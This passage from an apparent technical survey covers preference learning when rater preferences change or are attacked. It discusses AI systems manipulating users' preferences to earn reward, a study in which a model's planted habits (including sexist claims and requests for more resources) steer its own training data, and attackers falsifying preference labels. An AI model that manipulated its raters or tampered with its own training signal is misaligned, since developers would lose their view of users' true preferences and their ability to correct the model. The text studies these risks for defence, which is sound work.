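| Real-time reward | Bob's at each moment | Converted | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Bob's at the end | Converted | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | Bob's at the start | Left alone | Can lock in old preferences after a real change of mind |
| Natural shifts | Those he would have had without the AI | Left alone | Gives up on helping people to improve their preferences |
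| Constrained real-time reward | Bob's at each moment, but the AI must not alter how they develop | Left alone | May permit almost no action |
| Myopic reward | Bob's now, looking one step ahead | Left alone | Misses delayed harm |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer selects | Depends on the selection | Somebody must decide which preferences are right |
| ParetoUD | All those he could come to have, each of which must find the result at least as good as inaction | Left alone | Often permits only inaction |

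Most of the definitions protect Bob, but that protection looks less attractive in another case with the same payoffs. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and she doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudge and wants more. Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone and to nudge Diana. No rule that uses only the payoffs can tell the two cases apart, so someone has to judge which influence is legitimate.

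OpenAI's plan to weight long-term satisfaction has the same difficulty. Long-term satisfaction is a safer target than a thumbs-up when people come to regret bad advice, or lose trust in a site whose clickbait they first enjoyed. But it is more dangerous when the advice changes what people regret, because a longer view gives the system time to benefit from changing them. With Bob, manipulation benefits the AI only if it looks at least three rounds ahead.

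### When the model's own habits bias the data

A model can also influence its training without changing raters' minds, because raters compare replies that the model wrote. If its best replies share an irrelevant habit, the labels will appear to favour that habit. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, demonstrate this by training such a habit into Qwen2.5-7B. When a prompt contained "can you", the model wrote either a good reply that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that didn't, with roughly equal probability.

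GPT-4.1 then ranked four replies to each of 5,120 prompts, and the best and worst formed a preference pair. Only the winner mentioned AI in 41% of pairs, and only the loser did in 0.12%. With human raters, the figures were 36% and 1.3%. GPT-4.1 did not favor the word itself, since it chose the reply without "AI" 79% of the time when two replies had similar content. But the reward model learned only from which replies won, and it scored the version with "AI" higher in 77% of such pairs. After training with either PPO or DPO, the share of replies that mentioned AI rose from 19% to nearly 100%.

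The team varied the setup and measured the effect of choosing the best of 16 replies instead of taking a single one:

| Setup | One reply | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 60% |
| Habit not tied to "can you" | 45% | 97% |
| Replies with the habit only slightly better | 11% | 33% |
| Replies with and without the habit equally good | – | No increase |

Best-of-16 selection also amplified nine other planted habits, including sexist claims, promotion of Tesla and requests for more resources. Using an unbiased reward model did not prevent amplification. Four public reward models scored replies without "AI" higher than similar replies with it, but still selected more replies with "AI" because those replies were better. The biased data had a weaker effect on two models that lacked the planted habit. When Hahm and colleagues trained them on these data, mentions of AI rose from 10% to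 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other.

Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons eventually helped. After several rounds, almost every new reply mentioned AI, so the word no longer distinguished preferred replies from rejected ones. By the fifth round, training had largely stopped amplifying it, but the quality of the replies also improved more slowly. Two reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features had a similar trade-off. They held mentions of AI to 59% and 67% of replies, but the models trained with them beat the starting model only 64% and 70% of the time. A third design produced a win rate above 90%, but every reply mentioned AI. The team's detector, which looks for two distinct clusters of replies, had a false positive rate of 56%.

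The researchers planted the link between quality and habit, and they leave open whether ordinary training creates links strong enough to matter. Meta had a mild case of a related problem. Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from their reward model, but the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They traced the increase to the conversation histories in the training prompts, because the model tends to copy the style of earlier turns. Meta now cleans the prompts as well as checking the reward.

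## Can a learner tell a change of preference from an attack?

A learner can't always tell a change of preference from an attack, because an attacker can produce the same labels as an honest change of mind. When a response that used to lose starts to win, raters may have new tastes, someone may be falsifying labels, or the model may have changed its users, as it changed Bob. A developer needs information from outside the labels to separate these causes.

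### One set of labels, two histories

Suppose raters compare responses A and B in 1,000 rounds. A wins 73% of the first 500 and 27% of the last 500. At least two histories fit these results:

- **Honest change:** A's reward is one point above B's for 500 rounds. Raters then change their minds, and it falls to one point below.
- **Attack:** A's reward stays one point above B's throughout. From round 501, an attacker reverses 63% of the labels in which A won, which takes about 231 flips.

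Both histories give every possible sequence of labels the same probability, so neither more labels nor a better algorithm can tell them apart. If the developer thought an honest change was nine times as likely as an attack before seeing the labels, the odds are still nine to one afterwards.

But the right response depends on whether the change was honest or an attack. In the last 500 rounds, a learner that offers only A loses 0.23 in win probability per round if the change was honest, and nothing if it was an attack. A learner that offers only B loses nothing if the change was honest, and 0.23 per round if it was an attack. For any mixture of A and B, the losses in the two cases add up to about 116, so the learner must lose at least 58 in one of them, or a quarter of a point for each false label.

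A limit on the attacker's share of the labels rules out some explanations for a change in the recorded preference. If an attacker supplies 20% of the labels and always votes for B, A's share falls from 73% to 58%, so most of a fall to 27% would have to come from a real change in preference. But an attacker with the same share of the labels who switches votes can fake a change of up to 20 points, or hide a real one of up to 25. Suppose honest support for A drops from 62.5% to 37.5%. If the attacker votes for B before the drop and for A afterwards, A's recorded share stays at 50%.

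Li and Yu (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Change Point Detection*, prove a similar limit for numerical data. Each observation has a probability ε of coming from a source the attacker controls. If a change in the average is smaller than about √ε times the standard deviation of the noise, no method can reliably locate it, however much data there is.

Their algorithm compares robust averages on either side of each moment and ignores differences that the attacker could have caused. In a test on daily air pollution readings from Beijing, they planted a false change in January 2020. An existing robust method then reported only the false change and missed the two it had found in the original data. A version of their algorithm found the same two changes with and without the attack. The basic algorithm needs to know ε, which an operator collecting preferences would have to guess.

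### How each remedy weakens the other

Discounting old labels, as NS-DPO does, gives recent attackers more influence. Suppose an attacker supplies 20% of the labels in the last 5 of 100 equal batches. With equal weighting, the attacker's labels have 5% × 20% = 1% of the total weight. If each batch counts 0.9 times as much as the one after it, the last five batches have 41% of the weight and the attacker's labels have 8.2%. The table also shows what happens if the attack stops and honest batches follow.

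| Weighting | False labels' share after the attack | After 20 honest batches | After 50 honest batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Discount of 0.95 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| Discount of 0.9 | 8.2% | 1.0% | 0.04% |

Discounting therefore makes the attack stronger at first but shorter-lived. Immediately after the attack, the false votes hold 8.2% of the weight and can reverse any preference with a true reward gap below 0.18. Under equal weighting, that threshold is 0.02. In online learning, the damage may outlast the false labels because the model has changed which responses raters see.

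Distrusting surprising labels makes a learner slower to follow a real change of preference. Suppose a learner with a discount of 0.9 has seen a long history in which A leads by one point, and the raters' preference then genuinely reverses. If the learner uses every label, it switches to B after 7 batches. If it first discards the labels that are least likely under its current model, up to 20% of the total weight, it throws out votes for B and takes 12 batches to switch.

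The learner would never adapt to some changes of preference. As long as the model ranks A above B, B needs more than 60% of the recorded votes to overtake A after trimming. If honest raters now prefer B 57% of the time, the learner will keep offering A indefinitely. RCDB avoids this problem because it gives less weight to unfamiliar comparisons rather than to surprising labels, but it also assumes that the true reward never changes.

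### Guarantees that allow both

Some algorithms have guarantees even if an adversary sets the preferences in every round. Saha and Gaillard prove that, for any sequence of preferences, their algorithm's expected regret against the best fixed option is at most 4√(KT) + 1, for K options and T rounds. With ten options and a million rounds, the bound is about 12,650. However, this regret is calculated from the preferences that produced the recorded labels, including any that an attacker has falsified.

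Saha and Gaillard convert it to the true preferences by noting that falsifying one round changes the regret by at most 1, so C false rounds add at most C. They assume fixed true preferences, but this step also works if the preferences change. Bar-On and Mansour (2024), in *Non-stochastic Bandits With Evolving Observations*, prove the corresponding result for ordinary bandits. The true losses can be arbitrary, and regret against the best fixed option grows as √(KT) + C, up to logarithmic factors.

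A fixed benchmark is a weak test when preferences change. Saha and Gupta offer a better starting point. Their bound for DEX3.S holds against any sequence of options with at most S switches, even if the preferences vary arbitrarily between them. Adding the cost of false labels gives regret of roughly

$$\sqrt{SKT} + C$$

With ten options, ten switches, a million rounds and 1,000 false labels, this comes to 11,000 before constants and logarithmic factors. The learner needs to know the number of switches, S, but not the number of false labels, C.

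This bound covers both drift and corruption without requiring the learner to distinguish them. The learner follows the recorded labels and may lose up to one point for each false label. In the example with two histories, it would eventually follow the attacker.

*A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that one can also treat corruption as a kind of drift, but this gives a worse bound. In a duel, an isolated flip would count as two switches, one to the false preference and one back. With 1,000 flips, the number of switches S would be 2,000 and √(SKT) would be about 141,000, whereas counting the flips separately as corruption adds only 1,000 to the bound.

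Guarantees against the Borda winner are weaker. Saha and colleagues proved a rate of K^(1/3)T^(2/3) for adversarial preferences, which improves to (K/Δ²) log T if the best option has a fixed lead Δ. With a lead of 0.1, ten options and a million rounds, the bound falls from about 21,500 to 13,800, ignoring constants. In *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits*, Wu, Jin and colleagues (2023) let the weights of *d* features change in every round and achieve the best possible rate, (dT)^(2/3). Di and colleagues note that this result doesn't show how regret depends on the number of false labels.

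The combined bound for duels also requires the attacker to act before seeing which options the learner picks. In *Adversarial Bandits with Corruptions*, Yang, Hajiesmaili and colleagues (2020) study ordinary bandits with arbitrary rewards and an attacker who acts after seeing the learner's pick. They prove that this attacker can defeat any learner that does not allow for attacks and whose regret over T rounds would otherwise be of order √T. Over a million rounds, a budget of the order of 16,000 can cause regret of the order of 250,000. A good learner rarely tries an option that looks poor, so the attacker has to corrupt the rewards from only those few trials.

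The algorithm ExpRb adds a bonus to an option's reward when the probability of choosing it falls to a new low, because a false report then has the most influence. If ExpRb is given the attacker's budget, its regret against the best fixed option is of order √T plus the budget times log T. The proof assumes the true rewards are fixed before the first round. In a duel, an option's reward depends on which opponent the learner picks, so the result doesn't automatically carry over.

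### Evidence from outside the labels

**Rater identities** let a learner check whether the same people have changed their preferences or new people have arrived. If an attacker uses new accounts to lower A's share from 73% to 58%, established accounts still choose A 73% of the time. An honest change should appear in both new and established accounts.

Robust bandit algorithms rarely use this information. *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision making* (2025) notes that the main ones were designed for a single user and can't detect corrupted users among many. *Online Influence Maximization with Semi-Bandit Feedback under Corruptions* (2024) describes an exception that groups similar users and identifies the corrupted ones. An attacker can still vote honestly for months before starting to lie. If news changes many honest people's minds on the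 same day, their votes can also look coordinated.

Showing raters the same item more than once, as in the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, separates a change of preference from ordinary variation. A rater with a constant reward gap of 1 contradicts their earlier answer 39% of the time, however far apart the repeats are. If the gap reverses between sessions, the rate is still 39% within each session but 61% across the reversal. But repeats can't distinguish a rater who has changed their mind from an attacker who switches sides once.

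A developer could ask a trusted panel of raters they know to judge some of the same pairs. In the example with two histories, the panel would choose A 73% of the time during an attack and 27% of the time after an honest change of preference. The majority of 25 independent panel votes would indicate the wrong history less than 1% of the time.

Small or narrow attacks are harder to catch. Measuring a preference with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points takes about 400 votes. If an attack affects 100 prompts in a million, a panel that checks 1,000 at random has about a 10% chance of seeing one of them. The developer could send the panel the prompts on which public votes have moved, but this would miss an attack that hides a real change by keeping the votes the same. The panel must also resemble the users, or an honest change among users will look like an attack. An attacker could also try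 to join the panel or bribe its members.

**Response times** can also show how strong the preferences behind a split vote are, because people tend to decide faster when they strongly prefer one option. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, model a decision as evidence building up to a threshold. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A by 2 points and 40% prefer B by 4. A wins 54% of the votes, although the average reward favours B by 0.4. A learner can't detect this from votes alone, but response times can help because B's supporters decide faster.

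The method counts each choice as +1 or −1 and multiplies it by a weight that depends on the response time. The result converges to the average preference, even if every rater is anonymous and answers only once. The method beat one based on choices alone, both in simulations and on real choices between payoffs at different times. It could help a developer tell whether option A's lead has shrunk because everyone likes A less or because a group with strong views has arrived.

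Echenique and colleagues assume honest raters, and their formula gives fast choices much more weight than slow ones, even when the fast choices are lies. With the threshold set to 1, a choice made after 0.1 units of time has a weight of 9. A choice made after 1 unit, the average time for someone with no preference, has a weight of 0.16. One false click at 0.1 units counts as much as 58 clicks at 1 unit. A developer could ignore implausibly fast clicks, but an attacker's software can wait just long enough to avoid the filter.

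A later outcome can show that a label was false. In an example from Bar-On and Mansour, a click on an advertisement suggests interest, and a later purchase confirms it. Their algorithm replaces each early observation with the latest version and recalculates its totals. With K options and T rounds, its regret grows as √(KT + Λ), where Λ is the total error in all observations, with each error counted in every round until it is corrected. With ten options and a million rounds, 1,000 false observations can add 1,000 to the regret if nobody corrects them, but less than 1, ignoring constants, if each is corrected within four rounds.

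Four rounds is also about the longest delay the proof allows in this example. A delay of 100 rounds would require a run of at least 256 billion rounds. Outcomes expose factual errors better than they expose changes in taste. A security test can show that code is unsafe, but no later event can prove that a casual tone is better than a formal one. An attacker can fake a follow-up rating as easily as the first one, but it is harder to make unsafe code pass a test the developer runs.

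### Which honest changes should a model follow?

Even if every label is honest, a developer may not want the model to follow every change in a rater's preferences. Keswani and colleagues ask whether a model should align with a person's earlier preference, the later one, an average, or none of these. They argue that it should follow changes in moral reasoning but not those caused by fatigue or inattention.

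This is hard to apply even to their own data, where either reflection or tiredness could explain why some participants came to rely on fewer patient features. Comparing answers from the start and end of each session would help, because tiredness should build up during a session and fade before the next. If someone ignores a patient's years on the waiting list only in the last 20 of 60 questions, the earlier answers are a better guide to their preferences. If the change persists when the person is rested, reflection is more likely, although boredom with the whole study could persist too.

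The developer could also ask people why they changed, but the swapped-choice experiment suggests that their explanations would be weak evidence.

A developer could detect a model's influence on users' preferences by randomly assigning each user the old or new version. If only users of the new version come to prefer flattering replies, the new version probably caused the change. The comparison can't reveal influence that both versions share. It also can't show whether the influence is welcome, since a model can change people's preferences by teaching them something true.

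When the cause remains uncertain, the decision depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If following an attack would do ten times as much harm as ignoring an honest change, the developer should follow the new labels only if the probability of an honest change is above 91%, and otherwise wait and consult a panel. But waiting isn't always safer. Keswani and colleagues give the example of someone who adopts a fairer policy for allocating medical resources, where a model that keeps following the old policy could do serious harm.
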